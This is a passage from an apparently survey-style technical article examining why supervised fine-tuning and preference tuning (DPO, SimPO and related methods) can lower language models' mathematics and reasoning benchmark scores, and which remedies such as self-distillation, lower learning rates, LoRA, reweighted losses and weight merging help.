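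*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a report by the developer Motif Technologies, gives a more dramatic example from programming. It describes adding synthetic reasoning from two teachers to the training of a model with 12.7 billion parameters. The model's LiveCodeBench score was 51.78 without either addition. It rose to 63.69 with reasoning from seed-oss-36b and fell to 33.92 with reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger teacher.

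Motif Technologies suspects that the larger teacher's reasoning was too complex for the student and too different in structure. That is plausible, but Motif reports neither the size of the shift nor whether the student failed to finish more of its answers. Its results do show that choosing the larger teacher can make the student much worse.

### Surprising text and changed models

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* found in its Alpaca experiments that perplexity, a measure of how improbable the training text is, predicted the damage only weakly. This need not conflict with the results above, because perplexity describes the data before training and the shift describes the model afterwards, and the two can differ a lot.

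The two-part formula for the SFT loss shows how text like the number lists in those experiments can be improbable and still do little harm. Suppose a teacher writes random three-digit numbers from 100 to 999, and the student already considers all 900 equally likely. The loss is log 900, or 6.8 nats per number, which is very high, but the divergence between teacher and student is zero, so on average training does not push the student to change.

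Training settings also affect how much a model changes when trained on the same text. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general skills from training on specialist data, while producing similar gains in the specialist subject. The data's perplexity before training is the same at any learning rate, so it can't predict this difference. Chen and colleagues found that a smaller rate reduced forgetting but left their model short of the accuracy they wanted, even after more passes through the data.

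The shift is probably the better predictor because it reflects the text, the learning rate and the length of training. It is less convenient for choosing a dataset, since a team has to train the model before measuring the shift. But the team can track it during training using only examples of the new task.

### What the correlation leaves open

Something else, such as a high learning rate or very long answers, may cause both a large shift and a loss of skill. The experiment with specially chosen digit labels is the best evidence against this, but it used a tiny network. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how a large shift on the new task disrupts old skills.

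KL divergence also doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. A model that learns to solve a problem it used to fail must have changed its probabilities, perhaps by a lot. DeepSeek's R1-Distill version of Llama 3.1 8B must differ greatly from its base model, yet Harmon and colleagues found that it gained far more in mathematics than it lost.

The experiments with language models by Koh, Shenfeld and Chen and their colleagues all started from finished assistants, for which staying close to the original model is a more sensible goal. The Magpie students started as base models, which have to change considerably to become assistants, and this limits what the research can explain about them.

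The training data differed too. Of the 23 datasets Koh and colleagues used, Tulu 3 is the closest to a general assistant mixture, and it contains a lot of mathematics. Chen and colleagues trained on 13,000 instruction-following items and included MATH among their tests, but they report only the average loss over several tests. Neither team trained an assistant on ordinary conversation alone and compared the shift in the model with its mathematics score.

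## Does preference tuning lower mathematics scores?

Preference tuning shows more directly how chat training affects mathematical skill, because developers usually run it on general instructions and several teams have tested models on GSM8K before and after. Their results differ. In the best-known study, from 2024, two common methods lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by between 13 and 19 points. Other teams tested the same released models and found much smaller losses, and a team that followed nearly the same recipe in October 2026 found gains.

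### How models make preference data

A preference item consists of an instruction, a preferred answer and a rejected one. UltraFeedback is a widely used synthetic set. Its makers collected about 64,000 instructions from existing datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the roughly 256,000 answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes. The dataset's own paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), adds that every answer comes with a written critique. Developers pair an answer that has a high average score with a lower-scoring one and treat the first as preferred, so a wrong solution can be preferred if GPT-4 misses the error.

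*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) built its preference pairs differently for models that were already finished assistants. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback instruction, and a separate ranking model picked the best and the worst, so the pairs were closer to what the model would normally write.

### The DPO and SimPO losses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) turns each pair into a loss:

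L_DPO = −log σ(β[log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β[log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here x is the instruction, y_w the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l the rejected ("losing") one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a copy frozen before preference tuning. The term in each pair of square brackets measures how much more likely an answer has become during tuning. σ is the logistic function, and β sets how much a given difference counts. In practice, a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

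SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization, changes the formula to

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by it gives an average per token, so that length alone doesn't decide which answer looks more likely. γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should lead.

SimPO has no reference model, which cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% in a comparison by Meng and colleagues. Without one, nothing in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point, but they argue that a small learning rate and varied data keep it close enough in practice.

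### What happened to GSM8K

Meng and colleagues trained two base models, which they first fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset, and two assistants released by their makers. The chat score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Chat: before | DPO | SimPO | GSM8K: before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned on UltraChat | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 28.13 | 21.76 | 22.21 |
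| Llama-3-8B, tuned on UltraChat | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 46.32 | 38.67 | 31.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 40.49 | 40.33 | 35.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 68.69 | 49.81 | 50.72 |

Every chat score rose and every GSM8K score fell, although one fell by only 0.16 points. The other seven losses are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. MMLU moved by less than two points in all eight cases, so the losses were mostly in mathematics. Meng and colleagues found GSM8K the most volatile of their six tests, and suggest that the choice of data, the training settings or a mismatch in the chat template may be the cause.

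After the SimPO team released its Llama models, many users reported that the models did worse on GSM8K and MMLU. The team then retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at several learning rates, using preference pairs from a better ranking model, and tested it without worked examples. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the chat score rose from 26.0 to 44.6 and the GSM8K score fell from 78.5 to 77.0. Doubling the rate raised the chat score to 53.7 but lowered the GSM8K score to 57.4. This is probably the cleanest result in the study, since only the learning rate changed. It also suggests that most of the chat gain was possible with little loss in mathematics.

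Google's Gemma-2-9B-it didn't show the trade-off. SimPO raised its chat score from 51.1 to 72.4 and its GSM8K score from 87.4 to 88.0, and the learning rate made little difference.

### The same models under other tests

Two teams later ran their own tests of the released Llama models. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) apparently used the first SimPO version in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the second version, which was trained on the better-ranked pairs.

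| SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Tested by | GSM8K before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Meng and colleagues, five examples | 68.69 | 50.72 | −18.0 |
| First | Lu and colleagues, eight examples | 75.06 | 72.93 | −2.1 |
| Second | Meng and colleagues, five examples | 68.69 | 55.65 | −13.0 |
| Second | Meng and colleagues, no examples | 78.5 | 57.4 | −21.1 |
| Second | Liu and colleagues, leaderboard code | 75.7 | 70.7 | −5.0 |

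The loss attributed to the second version ranges from 5 to 21 points. Training was over before these tests, so the variation must come from the tests. The test without examples requires answers in JSON, and some of its large drop may come from correct answers that the grader couldn't parse. Still, all five comparisons show a loss, and I doubt grading explains all of it.

Lu and colleagues say that SimPO has a "seesaw" dilemma because the released model had the best chat score in their comparison but did worse on other tests. It lost only two points on GSM8K. When they ran SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct themselves, the GSM8K score stayed at 75.06 and the chat score rose less, from 22.92 to 31.29.

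Their results on Tulu2-13B, another fine-tuned model, don't suggest a trade-off between chat and mathematics. SimPO lowered the GSM8K score from 40.56 to 29.57 and the chat score from 9.99 to 7.84, whereas DPO raised both. The team used nearly the same training settings for every method, and those settings may not have suited SimPO.

The loss on Mistral is better supported. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lowered a fine-tuned Mistral-7B's GSM8K score from 38.8 to 31.8. This seven-point drop is close to the six points that Meng and colleagues reported. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score only slightly, from 75.7 to 75.4.

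*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adjust the strength of preference tuning. The method trains one added layer with DPO, then mixes the outputs of the tuned and untuned versions in any proportion. It can also make the effect stronger than in the tuned version alone. With stronger alignment, Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell from 82.22 to 65.50, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 57.01 to 54.74, a change that could be due to chance.

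Similarly, in conversations with a follow-up question, Qwen's second-turn score had fallen from 7.01 to 5.58 out of 10 at double strength, while Llama's had risen from 6.43 to 7.04. Zhu and colleagues attribute Qwen's decline to UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn conversations, but Llama improved after training on the same data.

### How a good answer can become less likely

The DPO and SimPO losses both depend on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so they can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose each answer starts with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the preferred one to −12 and the rejected one to −16. The preferred answer becomes about seven times less likely, and the rejected one about 400 times less likely. The gap grows from 0 to 4, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. If both answers are 20 tokens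 long, the SimPO loss with β = 2 and γ = 1 also falls, from 1.31 to 1.04.

The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair. For most chat questions, many of those answers are just as good. But 14 × 12 has only one correct value, so if the model becomes less likely to write 168, it becomes more likely to write a wrong answer.

Meng and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe a further problem with pairs of mathematical solutions. Changing one token can make a correct solution wrong, as when 2 + 2 = 4 becomes 2 + 2 = 5. The two solutions then share nearly all their text, so lowering the probability of the rejected one can easily lower the probability of the preferred one too.

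*AIPO* (2024) recorded falling log-probabilities for both preferred and rejected answers under a variant of DPO. In SimPO, a larger margin γ lowered the average log-probability of preferred answers. Both measurements cover only answers in preference data and don't show that correct GSM8K solutions became less likely, so the link between these drops and mathematics scores is still a plausible guess.

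### Adding a fine-tuning term

Pang and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer:

L = L_DPO − (α/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x)

The constant α sets the weight of the new term. In the example above, with α = 1, the term rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because the preferred answer has become less likely. Training could reach the same gap of 4 by leaving the preferred answer at −10 and moving the rejected one to −14, which would keep the term at 0.5. The combined loss is therefore lower in the second case, while the DPO loss alone is the same in both.

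Over several rounds of this training, GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. DPO on the same pairs without the term did much worse, even when it started from a model already trained on the preferred solutions with SFT. SFT alone also scored much lower, perhaps because it made the rejected solutions more likely along with the preferred ones. However, Pang and colleagues were teaching mathematics, so their result doesn't show that the term protects mathematical skill while a model learns from chat.

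Meng and colleagues tested that more directly. Adding an SFT term to SimPO raised the second Llama model's GSM8K score from 55.65 to 64.06, recovering almost two thirds of the loss. Its chat score fell from 53.7 to 41.4, still well above the original 26.0. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, where DPO had not harmed Llama's mathematics, the term left GSM8K unchanged and lowered the chat score from 23.20 to 20.62. Researchers still use the SFT term. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that it worked better than plain DPO for making a model less sycophantic.

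However, including an SFT term does not guarantee that mathematics scores will hold up. RRHF, a ranking method that includes one, lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K score from 28.13 to 4.78, the worst result in Meng and colleagues' tests. KTO, which learns from answers individually marked as good or bad, has no such term but raised the same model's score to 38.51. These two results are hard to explain if scores depend only on whether the probability of the preferred answer falls.

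### Preference tuning without a loss

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that preference tuning doesn't have to lower mathematics scores. In DPO, a pair has less effect on training as the gap between its two answers grows. Their method adjusts β during training to keep this effect near a chosen level. They followed SimPO's recipe of fine-tuning on UltraChat and then preference tuning on UltraFeedback, and compared many methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows their GSM8K scores beside the earlier ones. ORPO includes an SFT loss, and R-DPO adds a length correction to DPO.

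| Method | Llama-3-8B, Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 46.32 | 49.20 | 82.18 |
| DPO | 38.67 | 54.97 | 84.46 |
| SimPO | 31.54 | 52.54 | 84.84 |
| KTO | 38.97 | 53.37 | 84.99 |
| R-DPO | 39.27 | 39.58 | 84.23 |
| ORPO | 50.04 | 44.35 | 67.48 |
| LSC-DPO | not tested | 53.98 | 84.53 |

LSC-DPO raised GSM8K scores on both models and had the best chat scores. But ordinary DPO and SimPO also raised GSM8K scores, so controlling β can't be the reason mathematics scores didn't fall. The two studies' Llama results conflict almost entirely. DPO, SimPO and KTO lowered the GSM8K score in the 2024 study and raised it in the 2026 study, while ORPO raised it in 2024 and lowered it in 2026.

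The recipes are so similar that the disagreement is hard to explain. Qu and colleagues report that the released SimPO models gave "highly similar results" in their tests, but they don't give the scores. If they mean results similar to those of the models they trained themselves, the Llama model that scored 31.54 in 2024 would score around 52 in their tests, and most of the disagreement would come from grading.

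Qu and colleagues also cast some doubt on the chat gains. In 2024, Llama-3-8B scored 3.3 on Arena-Hard before preference tuning, 15.9 after DPO and 23.4 after SimPO. OpenAI has since retired the model that judged those answers, and Qu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the released models instead. The model without preference tuning then scored highest, at 26.4, followed by SimPO at 20.1 and DPO at 16.3. They caution that scores from the two judges may not be comparable.

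### What seems to decide the outcome

The effect clearly depends on the starting model. Gemma 2 kept its mathematics scores at learning rates that lowered those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and in tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen's scores fell far more than Llama's. But Qwen3-8B's scores rose in tests by Qu and colleagues, so the effect isn't fixed within a model family. A high starting score doesn't predict the result either. Gemma 2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B all began above 80% on GSM8K, and only Qwen2.5-7B had a large drop.

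The training objective also affects mathematics scores, but no method has avoided losses in every case. Meng and colleagues credit ORPO's SFT loss with preserving mathematical skill, yet in their results ORPO lowered the GSM8K scores of the two finished assistants they tuned by about four points each. On Qwen3-8B, the drop was almost 15 points.

When Meng and colleagues switched to a better ranking model for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's preference data, GSM8K scores rose for seven of the nine methods, by nine points each for KTO and R-DPO. The relative length of the preferred and rejected answers can also matter. Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B with DPO on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model scored 41.24 on GSM8K, slightly above its starting score, when the preferred answer was always longer, and 34.50 when it was always shorter. With the shorter preferred answers, the share of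 explicit instructions it followed on IFEval also fell from 37% to 6%.

DPO sums log-probabilities over every token, so a longer rejected answer can dominate the training loss. Lu and colleagues changed the calculation to sample the same number of tokens from each answer. With the same short preferred answers, the model then scored 41.70 on GSM8K and 33.93 on IFEval, so the original drop in scores from training on these pairs came largely from how DPO handles length.

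## What prevents or repairs the loss?

The best-supported remedy is to train a model on answers close to those it would write itself, but how those answers are obtained matters a great deal. One reasoning model lost more than half of its score on a hard mathematics exam after training on correct answers it had written while looking at a solution. Lowering the learning rate is easy and often helps, while new loss functions and averaging the weights of several models have mixed results. Most of these experiments used coding, science or mathematics data, so they are only indirect evidence about chat data.

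### Having the student rewrite the answers

In self-distillation, a model learns from text it has produced. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the model each instruction with its reference answer and asked it to rewrite the answer in its own words. For mathematical tasks, they kept the reference answer whenever the rewrite reached a different final answer. They then ran ordinary SFT on the new set.

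The student model, Llama-2-7B-chat, had already been trained as an assistant and scored 29.4 on GSM8K. Training it on the original answers in a function-calling dataset lowered the score to 21.5, a drop too large to be chance. Training on rewritten answers gave a score of 29.1, and the model also learned the new task slightly better. Rewriting helped mathematics much less on a programming dataset, where the GSM8K score was 23.2 with the original answers and 24.9 with the rewritten ones. This may be because answers that are mostly code leave little wording to change.

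Rewriting also protected chat ability. Training on GSM8K's own solutions cut the model's win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval from 66.0% to 23.4%, but the win rate was 66.7% after training on rewritten solutions.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out that the method lets the student see the reference answer, so it may write something it would be unlikely to write from the question alone. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a dedicated rewriter, a copy of the student with a small set of added weights. A rewrite earned a reward only if its final answer was right and another model approved its reasoning. It earned more if the original student would have been likely to write it from the question alone, and if it differed in meaning from the other rewrites.

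They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics and measured what happened to its other skills. The general tests in the table exclude mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.90 | 45.21 |
| SFT on the original answers | 21.81 | 37.26 |
| SFT on rewrites by the prompted student | 19.84 | 40.32 |
| SFT on rewrites by the trained rewriter | 21.12 | 43.17 |
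| Reinforcement learning instead of SFT | 19.83 | 43.18 |

The trained rewriter kept most of the gain in mathematics and avoided most of the loss elsewhere. Removing the reward for text the student would be likely to write lowered the general score to 39.37, so much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the data close to the student's own writing. Training the rewriter took 38 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for the SFT. A rewriter trained on mathematics also worked on logic and medical data for the same student, so a team could reuse it.

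### Training on the student's own attempts

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, made self-distillation on-policy. The student answers a question without help. A teacher, which is the same model with a reference answer added to its prompt, then assigns its own probabilities to every next token along the student's answer. Training reduces

L = KL(student given the question ‖ teacher given the question and the reference)

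The student generates new answers as it changes, so the training text stays current. In practice, swapping the two models in the formula gave better results.

The method works only if the teacher is correct and close to the student. On a task about choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the items on its own and all of them with a reference in its prompt. The prompted teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, while ordinary SFT moved the model by 1.26 nats. Across three new skills, the students learned more than with SFT, and their average score did not drop significantly on six older tests, none of which is mainly about mathematics.

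This training takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of a reference in its prompt. On science questions, it beat SFT by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter student and by four points with a 7-billion-parameter one, but did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter one. Koh and colleagues attribute this failure to poor teaching. When they had small Qwen2.5 models rewrite reference answers about tool use, only about 60% of the rewrites were correct, and 8.2% had lost their chain of thought.

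### The danger of showing the solution

A reasoning model with a solution in its prompt has little to work out, so it writes a shorter answer with fewer words of doubt or checking. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with 7 billion parameters solve 100 problems with and without a solution in the prompt. Including the solution cut the average answer from 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and the average number of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" from about 180 to nine.

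The team then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind:

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 92.19 |
| Written from the question alone | 51.04 | 40.00 | 90.93 |
| Written with a solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 65.52 |

The collapse probably happened because the model learned to write short, confident solutions without the information that had made them possible. An unfamiliar author or mathematical errors cannot explain it, since the same model had written all of these answers and all of them were correct.

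*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which four models each trained on 800 of their own solutions, generated without expressions of uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's AIME 2024 score fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The other three models' scores fell by the equivalent of two to four of the 30 problems. A drop of that size is weak evidence for any one model, but all four scores fell.

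On-policy training doesn't remove the danger. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models on mathematics while their teachers had the full solution in the prompt. All five got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 points on average across three competitions. With Qwen3-1.7B, the team also tried a larger teacher:

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average score |
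|---|---|
| None | 37.2 |
| Itself, with the solution in view | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution in view | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with only the question | 39.2 |

The three competitions have only 90 problems in total, so the gain from the larger teacher could be due to chance. The loss from self-distillation is better supported, because runs with other random seeds also scored below the starting models.

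Kaur and colleagues would have missed the damage if they had tested only with a short length limit. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did about as well as before or better. They fell behind at 32,000 tokens or more, where the original models used the extra tokens to check and revise. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution. Qwen3-4B lost nothing when the team turned off its chain of thought for training and turned it back on for the tests. This agrees with the Alpaca experiments, in which training on direct answers did less harm to mathematics done in a chain of thought.

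Shenfeld and colleagues had more success with the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think. On-policy self-distillation raised its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary SFT lowered it to 23.5%. This doesn't really contradict the mathematics results, because the medical references contained no chains of thought, which left the teacher less to copy, and the test covered the subject of the training data. An Olmo model also lost the least of the five that Kaur and colleagues trained.

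### TESSY: two models write one answer

TESSY, a method from *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, is meant to pass on a teacher model's ability without its style. The student and teacher take turns writing a single response. For example, the student might open with "Okay, let's see", and the teacher might then state how to break the problem into smaller ones. The student might add "Alternatively, here's an idea" before the teacher continues. The student writes the final answer after the reasoning ends.

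Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time. A small network then looks for the point where the text changes from connecting phrases to problem-solving, or the reverse. It deletes everything after that point, and the other model takes over. To train these networks, the researchers had the teacher mark the connecting phrases in samples of both models' reasoning.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B as the student and GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, and they answered 80,000 programming questions. OJBench tests programming, and the other tests in the table cover mathematics.

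| Training answers | OJBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 | 76.67 | 69.17 | 69.81 |
| Best of five by the unaided student | 18.32 | 75.42 | 66.77 | 69.53 |
| Student's, with the teacher's answer in view | 14.22 | 71.98 | 62.29 | 67.80 |
| Half the teacher's, half the student's | 11.85 | 75.21 | 61.56 | 68.60 |
| Teacher's | 8.73 | 76.88 | 66.46 | 67.76 |
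| TESSY | 25.43 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 69.80 |

Training on the teacher's own answers cut the OJBench score by more than half. TESSY raised it by almost seven points, even though the teacher wrote 78% of the tokens in TESSY's data. The contrast is much weaker in mathematics. On AIME 2025, the teacher's answers lowered the score by 2.7 points and TESSY raised it by 0.9, and both changes are less than one problem in 30. TESSY preserved mathematical skill, but the teacher's answers had done little damage to it.

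Plain self-distillation (third row) harmed the student's mathematical skill more than training on the teacher's answers did. The student had seen the teacher's answer when it wrote its reasoning, so this loss fits the results of Kim and colleagues. Training on answers the student wrote without seeing the teacher's was safer but taught it almost nothing.

The experiment doesn't prove that style explains TESSY's success. With answers limited to 40,000 tokens, TESSY's scored 11 points higher on OJBench than those of the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, apparently because the teacher often needed more tokens. TESSY's training answers may therefore have been better as well as more familiar. All the runs also used up to nine passes through the data and a fairly high learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. The teacher's answers might have done less damage with fewer passes or a lower rate.

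### SynthSelf: a larger relative rewrites the answers

Koh and colleagues designed SynthSelf for students too small to rewrite answers well. A larger model from the same family rewrites each reference answer, and the team discards every rewrite whose final answer doesn't match the reference's. They then train the student on the rest with ordinary SFT.

The team tested Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on chemistry, a mixture of sciences, tool use and medicine. The table shows results averaged over all students and subjects. The older tests are 14 benchmarks, some of which are mathematical.

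| Method | New task | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2 | 42.8 |
| SFT | 52.2 | 40.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 44.1 | 41.5 |
| DFT | 39.8 | 40.4 |
| ASFT | 46.1 | 41.8 |
| SynthSelf, 7-billion-parameter rewriter | 56.4 | 41.7 |
| SynthSelf, 14-billion-parameter rewriter | 56.4 | 41.8 |

SynthSelf raised the student models' scores on new skills about four points more than SFT did, and it roughly halved the small loss on older tests. But it preserved old skills only as well as ASFT, which uses a modified loss function, so its advantage is in learning new ones. The average over 14 tests could also hide a drop in mathematics.

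A more capable rewriter from another model family did not produce better students. Gemma-4-31B rewrote 99% of the tool-use answers correctly, compared with 84% for Qwen2.5-7B, but students learned the task about equally well from both. In chemistry, Gemma's students scored six points lower than Qwen's. Koh and colleagues call their rewriters "minimally larger" than the students, but that description doesn't fit the smallest student well, since even the 7-billion-parameter rewriter is 14 times its size.

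The main obstacle with chat data is filtering out bad answers. A program can compare final answers to chemistry questions, but it can't compare advice on a small kitchen in the same way. A team could still have a larger model from the same family rewrite its chat answers, but it would need another way to catch the bad ones.

### Gentler training

Lowering the learning rate can reduce the loss without new data. In the SimPO experiments on preference tuning, halving the rate avoided nearly all of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss on GSM8K and kept most of the chat gain. But a low rate doesn't always prevent the loss. Wang and colleagues used rates about a tenth of TESSY's, and ordinary SFT on mathematics still lowered three assistants' general scores by 17% to 19%.

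Low-rank updates, or LoRA, limit what training can change. For a weight matrix W, the method learns two thin matrices B and A and uses

W′ = W + BA

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but it does not reliably protect old skills. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while the added matrices B and A have about 131,000 in total at rank 16. Several of the clearest losses occurred with LoRA. Llama-2 lost eight points on GSM8K when Yang and colleagues used LoRA to train it on function-calling data, and most of the Alpaca experiments also used LoRA. When Qwen3-32B learned from Claude's answers, it lost about as much on GPQA with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. LoRA's more dependable benefit is that a team can remove the added matrices and get the original model back.

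### Giving improbable tokens less weight

A different approach changes the loss function. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token:

L = −Σ wₜ log pₜ, with wₜ = pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of the training token, and training treats the weight wₜ as a constant. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, explain the effect by the target probability that each training step sets for the token. In ordinary SFT the target is always 100%. In DFT it is pₜ + (1 − pₜ)pₜ, so the model hardly learns the tokens to which it gives the lowest probability. The target is 99% for a token that starts at 90%, 75% for one at 50%, and only 2% for one at 1%.

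DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the student model assigns low probability. This helps if those tokens reflect only the teacher's wording, but it hurts if they contain something the student needs to learn. Xie and colleagues found examples of both. Their method, Target-SFT, keeps this weighting but also uses a teacher's probabilities to suggest alternatives to an improbable token. The scores are averages over several mathematics or medical tests.

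| Base model and training data | Before | SFT | DFT-style weighting | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 14.26 | 12.99 | 24.20 | 26.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 mathematics | 15.76 | 40.55 | 32.20 | 49.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 22.55 | 47.41 | 38.60 | 47.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 48.48 | 40.36 | 47.42 | 52.72 |

Target-SFT had the best average in all ten combinations of model and data, although its lead over SFT was tiny for Llama on medicine. But these experiments measure how well base models learn a subject, not how well an assistant keeps its old skills.

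The evidence on old skills is less encouraging. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, DFT caused less forgetting than SFT, but the forgetting was still noticeable. Koh and colleagues found that small students forgot at least as much with DFT as with SFT, and learned much less. DFT's successor, ASFT, adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, and it led to less forgetting and more learning than DFT. For reasoning, the most relevant result is still Qwen3-32B's partial recovery on GPQA after training that left Claude's most surprising tokens out of the loss.

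### Merging model weights

Cohere's 2025 report on its assistant Command A describes merging models as a normal part of production. The company trained separate specialist models from the same starting assistant, in areas including mathematics, code and safety, and merged them into one. It then trained the merged model further, so the finished assistant's scores don't show how much skill the merging preserved.

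Harmon and colleagues tested whether merging can undo forgetting. They mixed a trained model with the version it came from:

θ = αθ_before + (1 − α)θ_after

where α is the share of the earlier version. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, even a small share of the earlier version made the trained model worse, and for OpenThinker3 the damage was severe. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

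Harmon and colleagues suggest that they may have merged too few models, since successful studies often combine eight or more, or that their models' weights may have diverged too much. The second explanation would also fit the gains from merging four models trained on random parts of one dataset, because those models had the same starting point and similar, fairly short training. An average of similar models is likely to work like each of them, but long training can change a network so much that a model halfway between the original and final weights does neither the original model's job nor the trained model's job well.

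### An order of steps

Suppose a team tunes a model on chat data and its mathematics score falls. The cheapest and best-supported steps come first:

1. Test the model from before the tuning and the tuned one again with the same prompt, grader and a generous length limit, and read some of the rejected answers. One Mistral assistant with a large apparent loss had often given the right answer in a form the grader didn't accept.

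2. If the model was already a finished assistant, train it briefly on chat answers it wrote before the tuning. This usually worked in the Alpaca experiments and requires no mathematics data.

3. If the team started from a base model, add worked mathematics to the chat data, because there is no earlier trained way of reasoning to restore. Magpie's booster set worked in this way. For a model that has already learned mathematics in an earlier stage, a few hundred solutions among the conversations may be enough, as they were for much of LLaMA-7B's loss.

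4. If the score is still low, repeat the tuning at half the learning rate or less and test the model at several points along the way. In preference tuning, an SFT term on the preferred answers is also worth trying. It helped one of the SimPO models, at the price of some chat performance.

5. If gentler training isn't enough, replace the other model's answers with the student's own. Qwen3-32B kept its GPQA score when it had answered the general instructions in its training data itself, but not when a Sonnet model had answered them. A reasoning model should write from the question alone, without a solution in view. If it can't yet produce good answers, a larger model from the same family or a method like TESSY can help.

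6. Try weighted loss functions and merging last, and compare them with ordinary SFT on the team's own data, since both have made some models worse. For merging, the random split, which helped both Llama-2 and Mistral on GSM8K, is a better starting point than averaging the tuned model with its earlier version.
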